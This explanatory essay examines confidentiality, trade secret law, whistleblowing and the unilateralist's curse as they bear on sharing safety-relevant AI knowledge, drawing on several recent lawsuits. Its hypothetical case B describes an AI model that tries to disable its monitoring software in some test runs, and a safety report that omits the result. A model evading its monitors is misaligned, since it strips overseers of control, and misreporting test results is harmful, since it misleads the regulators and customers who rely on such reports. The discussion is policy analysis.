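# Confidentiality and disclosure: how individuals decide whether to share safety-relevant AI knowledge

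## What is safety-relevant AI knowledge, and who has to decide about sharing it?

AI knowledge is safety-relevant if sharing or withholding it changes the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. It can be technical, such as a cheaper way to train a powerful model or a trick that gets a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. It can also be about conduct, such as a company skipping a safety test or publishing a better result than it got. AI companies hold much of this knowledge and use contracts and trade secret law to keep it confidential, but people with no employer in the field also come across it. Anyone who has it must decide whether to share it, and that decision can be hard.

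In Case A, an independent researcher, working alone on rented computers, finds a change to the way AI models learn that cuts the computing cost of training by 30 percent, so the same budget buys about 1.43 times as much training (1/0.7). She has no employer and has signed nothing. The same few lines of code also seem to produce models whose inner workings are easier to inspect, which would help safety researchers catch dangerous behaviour early.

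In Case B, a large AI company releases a model with a safety report. According to the report, the model never tried to switch off its monitoring software during testing. An employee finds an internal test, dated before the release, in which the model tried to do so in 6 of 200 runs. He does not know why the report omits the test. It may have been faulty, overlooked or deliberately left out. His contract requires confidentiality and forbids him to criticise the company.

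### Information hazards and evidence of risk

The researcher in case A has to worry about what happens if her finding spreads. This risk is usually called an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted such hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible leads others to work on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to dangerous information that has already been published. The researcher's code is a data hazard, and the principle behind it is an idea hazard. Even if the same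 trick has already appeared in a forgotten paper, her announcement could do harm by drawing attention to it.

Whether case A is a hazard depends on what one thinks of faster AI progress. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the rulebook of a company that works on AI alignment, lists new techniques for training networks faster as hazards by default, because Conjecture wants to avoid hastening artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can). The list even includes letting outsiders learn that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique for that purpose. Someone who thinks that cheaper training mostly helps universities and small laboratories would see case A as an ordinary discovery that also helps safety. Bostrom's catalogue cannot settle the disagreement, because he described kinds of harm and deliberately left open how they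 weigh against the benefits of information.

In case B, the harm comes from withholding the test result, which is evidence of risk, meaning information that shows a system or a company's conduct is more dangerous than outsiders know. Customers and regulators rely on the safety report, so they are misinformed while the result stays inside the company. The company might still call the result sensitive, and publishing it probably would hurt the company. But harm to a company's reputation differs from danger to the public, and Conjecture's policy separates the two by excluding public-relations hazards from its scope. Bostrom makes a related point with the example of a fugitive criminal. It is an information hazard for the criminal if the police learn where he is, but the harm that follows can be a good thing.

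The result in case B may reveal a breach of the law. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), large developers of the most powerful models must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the employee can't tell whether a file was overlooked or deliberately hidden. Evidence of risk also need not involve lawbreaking. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use to them because the risks they feared were not yet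 illegal.

The same finding can be both an information hazard and evidence of risk. Suppose a tester discovers a jailbreak, a form of words that makes a model give instructions it should refuse. The safeguard's failure is evidence of risk that the public has an interest in knowing about, but the wording itself is a tool for anyone who wants the instructions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that people can often reuse a jailbreak for one model on many others. Warning a single company therefore leaves the others exposed, while sharing the wording with everyone helps attackers. The report proposes that general details about a risk can go to the public, while specific details of a vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it. This works less well when the news that a safeguard fails is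 itself a strong hint about how to get past it.

Cases A and B are both mixed to some degree. The California Legislature defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the researcher's change in case A saves money by reducing operations, a developer could use 0.7 × 10^26 operations to get the result that used to take 10^26, and stay under the threshold. Lawmakers would want to know that. The file in case B may contain the prompts that provoked the model, and those should not be on a public website.

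### Who holds the knowledge, and what binds them

An employee normally signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract promising not to reveal specified information. Trade secret law also applies. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, counts facts an employee has memorised if they meet the definition. So the employee in case B gains little legal protection by leaving the file on the server and describing it from memory. It is less clear that "6 of 200" is a trade secret, since its value would have to come from competitors not knowing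 it, but a broadly worded NDA could cover it anyway.

The law offers some protection against these duties. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Such punishment, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit, is called retaliation. The protection can be narrow. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so whether it protects the employee in case B may depend on his job description.

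Many of these promises still bind employees after they leave. One is the non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of a company, even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. It can bar a former employee from saying publicly that the company takes safety lightly, which an NDA alone would not. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause.

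The practice continues at Google DeepMind in Britain, where contracts bar staff from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google has dropped the post-employment part for new hires. Existing contracts are unchanged, and current staff want the clause removed from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. British law already voids any such term to the extent that it would block a protected disclosure, meaning one that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and shows a specified failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it would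 frighten colleagues anyway. That seems right, because a person who has to guess whether a court would side with them may well keep quiet.

Insiders are current employees, former employees, and contractors. Contractors can owe the same secrecy as employees but have less protection. Bommasani and colleagues consider whether whistleblower law should cover contractors a central question, since wider coverage brings more accountability but may require developers to build extra reporting channels. A federal bill still pending in early November 2026 would cover independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

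An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a company's models or practices, usually under an agreement with the company. That agreement can limit what the evaluator publishes, so Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether the developer paid for an evaluation and whether the evaluators were free to disclose what they found. Researchers who test a public chatbot on their own initiative have no such agreement, but they have accepted the product's terms of service, which often prohibit safety research. The company can ban them from the platform or threaten to sue.

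That leaves the unaffiliated holder, a person like the researcher in case A, who has safety-relevant knowledge and no contract covering it. Trade secret law does not stop her from sharing it either, because the United States Code excludes independent derivation from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. This is true even if a company found the same trick a year ago and guards it closely. She is bound only by her own judgement and any promise she has made, for instance to a friend who checked her results. The people she tells are just as free to share it, unless she gets them to promise confidentiality first.

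People who hold this knowledge also change roles. The researcher may take a job with an AI company and sign an agreement that covers her unpublished work. The employee may resign. His duties of secrecy would probably stay much the same, but his legal protection might change.

### Content, recipient, time and detail

People who hold safety-relevant AI knowledge have more options than silence or publication. They can choose what to share, with whom, when and in how much detail.

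Under Conjecture's policy, secret information goes only to individuals on a written list, private information to particular groups, and public information to anyone. The reason for short lists is that each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or 21 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent. These figures are crude because they are based on the assumption that one person's lapse has no bearing on another's, but the direction is clear enough.

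Whether the law protects a report also depends on who receives it. California's law allows a covered employee to report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but it does not list newspapers.

Sharing information can lead to a dispute even when the company has given the recipient access. OpenAI had allowed researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine internal records of a hack carried out by OpenAI's own agents. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing any intellectual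 property. OpenAI says that all three broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. These statements don't establish who is right, but the two men's accounts concern private conversations with evaluators rather than publication.

Timing matters in both cases. In case B, a report from the employee a week before the release could stop a dangerous model from going out, but a year afterwards it may do little more than correct the record. For flaws that somebody can fix, computer security has an established routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. Case A has no flaw to fix and so no natural deadline. A researcher who waits can still publish later, but publication is permanent, as Conjecture warns its staff.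 However, if other people are about to find the same trick, a long wait prevents little harm and delays the safety benefit.

People who share safety-relevant knowledge must also decide how much detail to give. The employee in case B could report that the published safety report leaves out a relevant test, add the figure of 6 in 200, or hand over the full logs with the prompts. For a regulator deciding whether to investigate, the figure and the date of the test would probably be enough. The California Legislature lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other grounds, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and to keep the full text for five years. An individual can likewise say openly that they are withholding something. But Bostrom observes that an adversary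 who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

The content of a disclosure is the hardest of the four to adjust in case A, because the same lines of code produce both the gain in safety and the gain in speed. The researcher cannot share one without the other, even with a safety laboratory, whereas the employee in case B can disclose the discrepancy without the prompts. The researcher can still choose whom to tell and when, but she has no contract with any recipient that would stop them from passing the finding on.

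## How do firms keep knowledge secret by contract and trade secret law?

The two main legal tools firms use to keep knowledge secret are nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and trade secret law. An NDA can cover almost anything the firm wants kept secret, but it binds only the people who sign it. Trade secret law covers a narrower range of information but can apply to people who never signed anything. Most firms use both, along with restricted access and pay that staff would lose if they broke the rules.

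### The parts of an NDA

Suppose the employee in case B signed a fairly standard NDA on his first day. It begins with the parties, who are the employee and the company, usually with its subsidiaries. If he tells his sister about the missing test, she breaks no contract by repeating it, because she isn't a party to it.

An agreement's scope depends on how it defines confidential information. Some NDAs, especially those between two businesses, cover only documents marked as confidential. Employment agreements are usually broader and cover any non-public information the employee learns through work, including the fact that anyone ran the test.

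Exclusions then narrow the definition. They typically cover information that is already public (unless the employee made it public), that he knew before he joined, that he got from someone free to share it, or that he worked out without the company's material. NDAs also tend to allow court-ordered disclosures, and American employers must tell staff about a federal immunity for certain confidential reports to the government. If the researcher in case A later joined an AI company, she would want dated notes proving that she found her training trick before she signed, so that the exclusion for prior knowledge would cover it.

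NDAs between businesses often last two to five years. Employee NDAs may have no end date, or may last as long as the information stays secret. Many AI training techniques will have lost their commercial value within five years. Most evidence of risk would also come out too late to be useful if it were kept secret that long. The model in case B, for example, might be out of use within two years.

When the employee leaves, he must hand back his laptop and documents and delete any copies. He will still remember the test, but he will have no proof, and the company can say he misremembered.

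The final part covers remedies. The employee usually agrees that money alone would not make up for a breach, which helps the company get an injunction, a court order to stop. The company can also claim damages, but it normally has to prove what the breach cost, which is hard if the disclosure was merely embarrassing. Some agreements send disputes to private arbitration, so the public may never learn of them.

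### What the signer gets in return

American courts generally enforce a promise only if something is given in exchange. For a new employee, that is usually the job. AI companies also pay many staff partly in equity, which usually vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves early, willingly or not, normally loses the rest. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale and lets the holder take part. A company can also ask a departing employee for a new promise and make their equity depend on it, as OpenAI did with Kokotajlo.

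For well-paid staff, this money is probably a stronger reason to keep quiet than the threat of a lawsuit. A company can dismiss someone whose shares have yet to vest without going to court, while winning a lawsuit takes evidence, lawyers and time. After defeating a trade secret claim by Elon Musk's company xAI before trial, OpenAI asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, which it described as only part of what it had spent, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. Suing also draws attention to the secret, and EU lawmakers noted when they wrote common rules on trade secrets that owners often decline to sue for fear of losing the secret in the proceedings. Few employees could pay for the damage that a leaked training method might do.

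The threat of a lawsuit matters more to people with little equity. A contractor who would win in court may not be able to afford the litigation.

### What counts as a trade secret, and as taking one

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended an older chapter of the federal code to give owners of trade secrets in the United States a right to sue under federal law. Until then they had relied mainly on state law. The EU adopted its trade secrets directive a few weeks later, and member states had until June 2018 to write it into national law.

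Much like American law, the directive requires a trade secret to be secret, valuable and protected by reasonable steps. Whether information is secret depends on what people who normally work with that kind of information know. A recipe for training a model can therefore be secret even if every ingredient has been published, as long as the exact combination has not.

NDAs, passwords and access lists all count as evidence that a company took reasonable steps to keep information secret. A company that lets every visitor read a document will struggle to claim it as a trade secret later. This gives companies a reason to make everyone sign an NDA, including people who see little of value.

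The value test is the hardest to apply to case B. The preamble to the EU directive helps the company more than the American definition does, because it suggests that information has commercial value if disclosing it would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. A bad test result could fit that description. But the preamble also refers to a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and the company may not have one if it misled the public.

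Simply knowing a trade secret is lawful. The unlawful act is misappropriation, which in American law takes two main forms:

- A person acquires the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. These include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic spying and persuading someone else to break a duty of secrecy.
- A person discloses or uses the secret without the owner's consent, having obtained it improperly or under a duty to keep it confidential.

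The employee in case B opened the file as part of his job, so he acquired its contents lawfully. But if the file contains trade secrets, he would still misappropriate them by publishing it, because he owed the company a duty of secrecy. His sister could also be liable if she passed them on knowing about his duty, even though she signed nothing. Someone who receives a secret by accident, such as in a misdirected email, can also be liable for using it if they learn of the mistake before they have come to rely on the secret.

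European law is similar. EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, the official summary of the directive, lists unauthorised copying as an unlawful way to acquire a secret and breach of a confidentiality agreement as an unlawful way to disclose one. The directive also covers people who should have known their source was acting unlawfully.

### Injunctions, damages and prison

An American court can issue an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation of a trade secret, but not one that stops a person from taking a new job. Any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence that the person is threatening to misuse the secret, not merely on the fact that they know it. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize property, such as a hard drive, before the accused person can respond. A hearing must normally follow within seven days, and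 anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can claim damages.

The owner can also recover its own losses and any further profit the other side made from the secret. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. Suppose a stolen training method costs its owner $1 million in lost business and earns a rival another $500,000. Ordinary damages would be $1.5 million, and the court could add up to $3 million, for a total of up to $4.5 million plus legal fees. Alternatively, the court can set damages at a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost. The owner has three years to sue after it discovers the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

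Courts in the EU can grant injunctions and damages too, and can order the recall or destruction of goods that benefited significantly from a stolen secret. Member states can set time limits of up to six years for claims. Before granting an injunction, a court must consider the public interest and fundamental rights along with the value of the secret. Member states may limit the damages employees owe if they acted without intent.

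The United States also has two criminal offences, both older than the 2016 Act. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. The person must intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, and requires that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. An employee who publishes a test result out of concern for the public probably lacks the economic purpose required for theft, but the company could still bring a civil claim, which needs no such purpose. The EU directive covers only civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to national law.

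### Where protection stops

The owner of a trade secret has no exclusive right to the idea behind it. Anyone who discovers the same thing independently may use or publish it, as the researcher in case A could. Reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) is also lawful. If a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), outside engineers can study them for clues about the model's design. But someone who has agreed by contract not to reverse engineer a product may be in breach if they do, even though trade secret law would have allowed it.

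The directive also gives no ground for restricting employees' use of the experience and skills they honestly acquire in the normal course of their work. An engineer who changes jobs can still use her sense of when a training run is going wrong, but she can't take a file of her old employer's exact settings or reproduce them from memory. Much of what she knows is harder to classify. If her old team spent six months on an approach that failed, hearing about it would save her new employer time and money, yet she could hardly forget it when someone proposes the same approach.

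Protection also ends once the information becomes generally known. The person who leaked it can still owe damages, and under the directive he cannot avoid an injunction on the ground that the information is now public if he made it public himself. But other people are generally free to use what has become common knowledge, and a court cannot undo the disclosure. The law therefore helps contain an information hazard mostly by deterring leaks.

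### A simple model of deterrence

Let G be what a disclosure is worth to the person making it, p the chance that the company traces it to them, and L what they lose if it does. They stay silent if

G < p × L

Suppose the employee in case B is considering an anonymous leak, and would lose his $2 million in equity if the company identified him. Suppose also that the company sues one leaker in ten, and that a lawsuit would cost him $500,000. That adds an expected $50,000, so L is $2.05 million. Finally, suppose he would give up $300,000 for the public to know about the test. These numbers are invented, as are the chances of being traced in the table below.

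| Who can open the file | Chance of being traced | Expected loss with equity | Expected loss from a lawsuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 staff, no log | 5% | $102,500 | $2,500 |
| 400 staff, every opening logged | 40% | $820,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 staff, every opening logged | 80% | $1,640,000 | $40,000 |

With his equity at stake, he leaks the result only if the company keeps no log. He stays silent once the chance of being traced exceeds about 15 percent (300,000 / 2,050,000). If he had no equity and feared only a lawsuit, he would leak it in all three situations. Lost salary and a damaged reputation would raise the figures in the last column, but a skilled AI engineer may find another job quickly.

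Access controls and logs make an employee who discloses information easier to trace, because access controls shorten the list of suspects and logs record who opened or copied the file. The risk also depends on what he discloses. Many colleagues could be the source of a claim that a relevant test is missing from the report, but the exact figure leads the company to one file and the people who opened it.

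Equity also gives him a reason to keep quiet even if nobody would ever identify him. If news of the test lowered the company's value by 5 percent, his shares would lose $100,000.

A more serious problem with the model is that G includes only what the disclosure is worth to the person making it. A thief who sells a training method receives the full price, while the employee in case B receives almost none of the benefit, which goes to customers and the public. A penalty could therefore deter the employee but not a thief with a rich buyer, even if the employee's disclosure would do far more good than harm. People with strong convictions may not weigh things this way at all. For example, someone who resigns and criticises the company openly makes p equal to 1 and accepts the loss.

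### Ding, xAI and Apple

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networking hardware and software in Google's AI data centres, and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. By then he had founded a company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge so that he appeared to be at the office.

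In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until later in 2023.

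The theft convictions stood. They carried a combined maximum of 70 years, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that this was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

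In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. For deterrence, the year he spent copying files may matter as much as his sentence. He kept his job while uploading files month after month, so he probably thought he was unlikely to be caught.

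xAI had difficulty holding its former employees' new employer, OpenAI, responsible for the alleged theft of trade secrets. It sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Eight xAI staff had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI alleged that two of them, including Li, had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She dismissed it for good on 15 June, calling further attempts "futile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*.

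By then the case had narrowed to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had revealed how it trained its Grok 4 model, and that he had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". According to Mondaq, the judge found two gaps in the claim. OpenAI's engineers could have thought the word referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment process private, so the slide did not establish that they knew they were seeing xAI's secrets. And even if Li revealed secrets, xAI had alleged only that OpenAI received them passively, which does not count as acquiring them. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* adds that, according to the ruling, asking candidates about their past work does not amount to inducing them to reveal secrets.

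An employer could still be liable if it used what it had heard, knowing that the speaker owed someone else a duty of secrecy. The ruling also did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li, who has denied wrongdoing. According to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal the dismissal, hours before OpenAI filed its request for legal fees.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but it has gone much better for Apple than xAI's suit against OpenAI went for xAI. Apple alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop, used a login flaw to reach Apple's network after he left, and downloaded dozens of files while working for OpenAI. It also says that OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. xAI's complaint lacked such claims of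 active taking.

Apple also alleges that the hardware chief and his colleagues sent recruits an internal document describing the forensic checks Apple runs on departing staff. If so, recruits who planned to take something would have had a better idea of how to avoid detection.

OpenAI denies the allegations. At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI in turn accuses an employee who went back to Apple of having sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. On 28 October, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI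 information* (2026) reported that OpenAI must hand over more details of its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices. No court has yet decided whether either company's accusations are true.

### What leaks through job moves and talk

All three disputes began with files or a presentation that someone could describe in court. Engineers also leave with much of what they know in their heads, which creates no such evidence. California, where many AI companies are based, voids non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a rival. Since January 2024 it has also required employers to tell staff that such clauses are void. Mondaq calls trade secret law one of the few options left to a company that cannot stop an engineer from joining a competitor. It reports 1,552 new federal trade secret cases across all industries in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024.

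A company in California cannot get around the state's ban on non-compete agreements by arguing that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Courts in many other places accept this argument, known as inevitable disclosure. California's courts reject it because it would work like a non-compete agreement, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*. The old employer has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret. Apple won a 2020 case brought by Hooked Media Group on a similar principle, that hiring people who remember a competitor's information is not misappropriation without some further wrongful act.

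Conversation is even harder to police. An engineer who tells a friend at another laboratory that a certain approach "didn't work for us" has probably broken her NDA, but access logs don't record conversations. If she has $2 million in equity at stake and there is a 0.5 percent chance that the firm will trace the remark to her, her expected loss is about $10,000. She may not think about the risk, or even notice that she has revealed anything.

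Leaks like this spread technical ideas more easily than evidence of risk. Someone who hears a hint that a training trick works can test it on their own computers. But if the employee in case B tells friends that his company left a test out of its safety report, they can't check. To persuade a regulator or the public, he would probably need the file, and the company can restrict and log access to it and make him return it.

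## Why do these tools work poorly for people outside any firm?

In case A, no company can restrict the researcher's access to her own files, log what she opens or make her return anything. She has no contract to breach, no equity and no employer who could dismiss her, so her loss if someone traces the disclosure to her (L in the deterrence model) is close to zero. It therefore makes no difference how easily someone could trace it.

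She probably wants them to. Scientists win honours and prizes by being original and first, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that publishing first would bring her grants and job offers worth $100,000, that coming second would bring nothing, and that there is a 20 percent chance someone else will publish within six months. Waiting that long costs her $20,000 on average, and never publishing costs her the full $100,000. Her only reason to stay silent is concern for other people. If she expects publication to do $10 million of harm to others, she will prefer silence only if a dollar of harm to them matters more to her than losing a cent herself. Plenty of people care that much about a harm they believe in, but this harm is speculative and the credit is fairly certain.

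### The finder owns the secret

In case A, the researcher owns the trade secret. As long as she keeps the code reasonably private, she can sue someone who steals it, but she is also free to post it online. Trade secret law leaves that choice to her because it exists to protect the commercial value of secrets, not public safety.

A company that found the same trick would be just as free to publish it, but it would have a commercial reason to keep it secret, since the trick is worth more while competitors lack it. She earns nothing by keeping it secret because she has no models to sell.

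### Nobody to sue, and little to sue for

Someone outside any firm could still use contracts to bind the people she tells. But a friend could sign an NDA, check her results, and then post the code under a false name.

The people a dangerous model might one day harm have the most to lose, but none of them signed the NDA. Contracts can give rights to outsiders, but usually only to those the parties clearly meant to benefit, and a court is unlikely to accept "the public" as one. Outsiders would also find it very hard to prove that a particular leak caused a particular disaster. And if the parties agree to cancel the NDA, nobody else can object.

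The researcher did sign, so she can sue. But contract damages cover only what the breach cost her, which may be nothing because she never meant to sell the technique. The NDA could set a $1 million penalty, but American courts tend to reject sums that punish rather than estimate a real loss, and the friend may not have $1 million. A trade secret claim looks more promising because a court can award a reasonable royalty, but she would have to argue that AI companies would have paid well for a technique she wanted none of them to use. She could seek an injunction without putting a price on the harm, but it would help only if she learned of the friend's plan before he carried it out.

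Few individuals could pay legal fees like those OpenAI incurred against xAI. Someone who shared code with friends would also have to find out which of them posted it. She can't see what they copy on their own laptops, and an anonymous post might come from a stranger who found the trick independently. If a friend thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she will identify him, a 10 percent chance that she would then sue, and a loss of $50,000 if she did, his expected loss is $250.

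An NDA with friends also does not bind other people who make the same discovery, since they have no obligation to each other and may not know of each other. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger the split, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he vowed to tell no one and assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. If he had signed a contract to stay silent, it would not have bound those scientists. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

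### Arrow's information paradox

Suppose the researcher asks an engineer to sign an NDA before she explains her trick. He doesn't know what he would be promising. The trick may be worthless, or his own team may already use it, in which case his signature could cause trouble later. So he asks her to explain first, and once she has, he has no need to sign. Even if he signs out of politeness, the promise may not be enforceable, because she has already given away the only thing she had to offer in exchange.

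The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox from the buyer's side in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free. Secure property rights would remove the problem, because the seller could reveal the idea and still charge for its use. But Arrow thought no law could make something so intangible fully ownable, since using information reveals at least part of it and staff carry it from firm to firm.

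Firms avoid the paradox by hiring people, who sign a general NDA before they hear any particular secret. A researcher outside any firm can't do this because they have no job to offer.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that the paradox is less severe than it looks. Buyers can often tell in advance whether information would be relevant to them, so their doubts are instead about whether the seller was capable of finding it and will reliably hand it over. In case A, the researcher can say she has cut training costs by 30 percent without revealing how. Any AI company could work out what that is worth, but might not believe a stranger. She could prove it by training a model while the company monitors the computing bill without seeing the code.

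This might persuade a company that wants cheaper training to sign, but such a company is the listener she has most reason to worry about. Making the claim also hints at what she knows. A safety researcher who cares mainly about how models work inside would learn little from the computing bill.

A patent is another way around the paradox, as Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article on secrecy and private inventors. The inventor can show the idea to buyers because the law stops them from using it without permission. But an American patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so a patent would protect the researcher's income but also publish the hazard.

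Arrow thought that information which costs nothing to pass on should ideally be free to everyone, so from that point of view the difficulty of owning it was an advantage. That holds for harmless information, but easy copying is a problem when the information is hazardous.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten people have each found the trick, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging publication to be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one publishes and causes the harm.

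Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic judgement decides, so harmful acts happen too often. If there are N holders and each has a chance e of making the mistake, the chance that someone publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − e)^N

In their model, each holder's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error. A holder mistakes a harmful act for a good one if the error is large enough, so e shrinks as the harm grows. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, e is about 16 percent, and with four holders P is about half. If the true value is −3, e is about 0.1 percent, and P is only about 1 percent even with ten holders. The curse is therefore weakest for findings that hardly anyone could mistake for safe, which excludes Case A because people disagree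 about whether cheaper training is harmful at all.

The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. Under that assumption, with five holders and a true value of −1, P is 58 percent. If each holder also values the credit for publishing at 0.5 on the same scale, P rises to 84 percent, because holders will publish even when they think publication is mildly harmful.

The formula holds only if the holders' errors are independent, but researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same people may well make the same mistakes. The table gives P for three cases. In the first, each holder errs independently 10 percent of the time. In the second, the error rate is still 10 percent, but half the time a common influence leads all the holders to the same judgement. In the third, errors are independent and the rate is 20 percent.

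| Holders | Independent, 10% each | Shared judgement half the time | Independent, 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 99% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse as long as each person is no more likely to be wrong than before. If all ten holders always judged alike, P would be 10 percent, the same as for one holder. But a common influence can also make everyone more likely to be wrong. In a field where people see publishing as a virtue, each holder's chance of error, e, might be 20 percent rather than 10.

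Correlated opinions also make asking around less useful. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues, imagines a population in which most people take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement looks like a large majority but provides little more evidence than one opinion.

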